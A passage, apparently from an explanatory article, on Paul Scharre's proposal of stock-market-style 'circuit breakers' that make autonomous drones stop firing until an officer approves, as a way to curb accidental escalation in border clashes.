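A phone call may come too late if machines are exchanging fire every few seconds. Paul Scharre, the former Pentagon official who opposes a total ban, has suggested "circuit breakers" against this kind of escalation, modeled on those in the stock market. In May 2010, automated trading helped cut the value of American shares by about a trillion dollars in minutes, though most of it soon came back. Exchanges now halt trading automatically to give people time to find out what is wrong.

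Nobody can halt a whole battle in this way, but an army can make its own drones stop firing or withdraw until an officer approves further attacks. In the earlier example of a border clash, the two sides' drones fired more than 4,000 shots in all, doubling the number at each turn. If one side's drones had stopped after the third turn, the total would have been seven.

A circuit breaker works even if only one side has it, as long as the other side's drones fire only in reply. It fails against a deliberate attack, because the enemy could use the pause to destroy drones waiting for permission to shoot back. An army might therefore accept circuit breakers on peacetime border patrols, where a mistake is more likely than an invasion, and switch them off once a war begins. Unlike a ban, they don't require trust in a rival, so governments could start using them before the experts in Geneva meet again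 in March.
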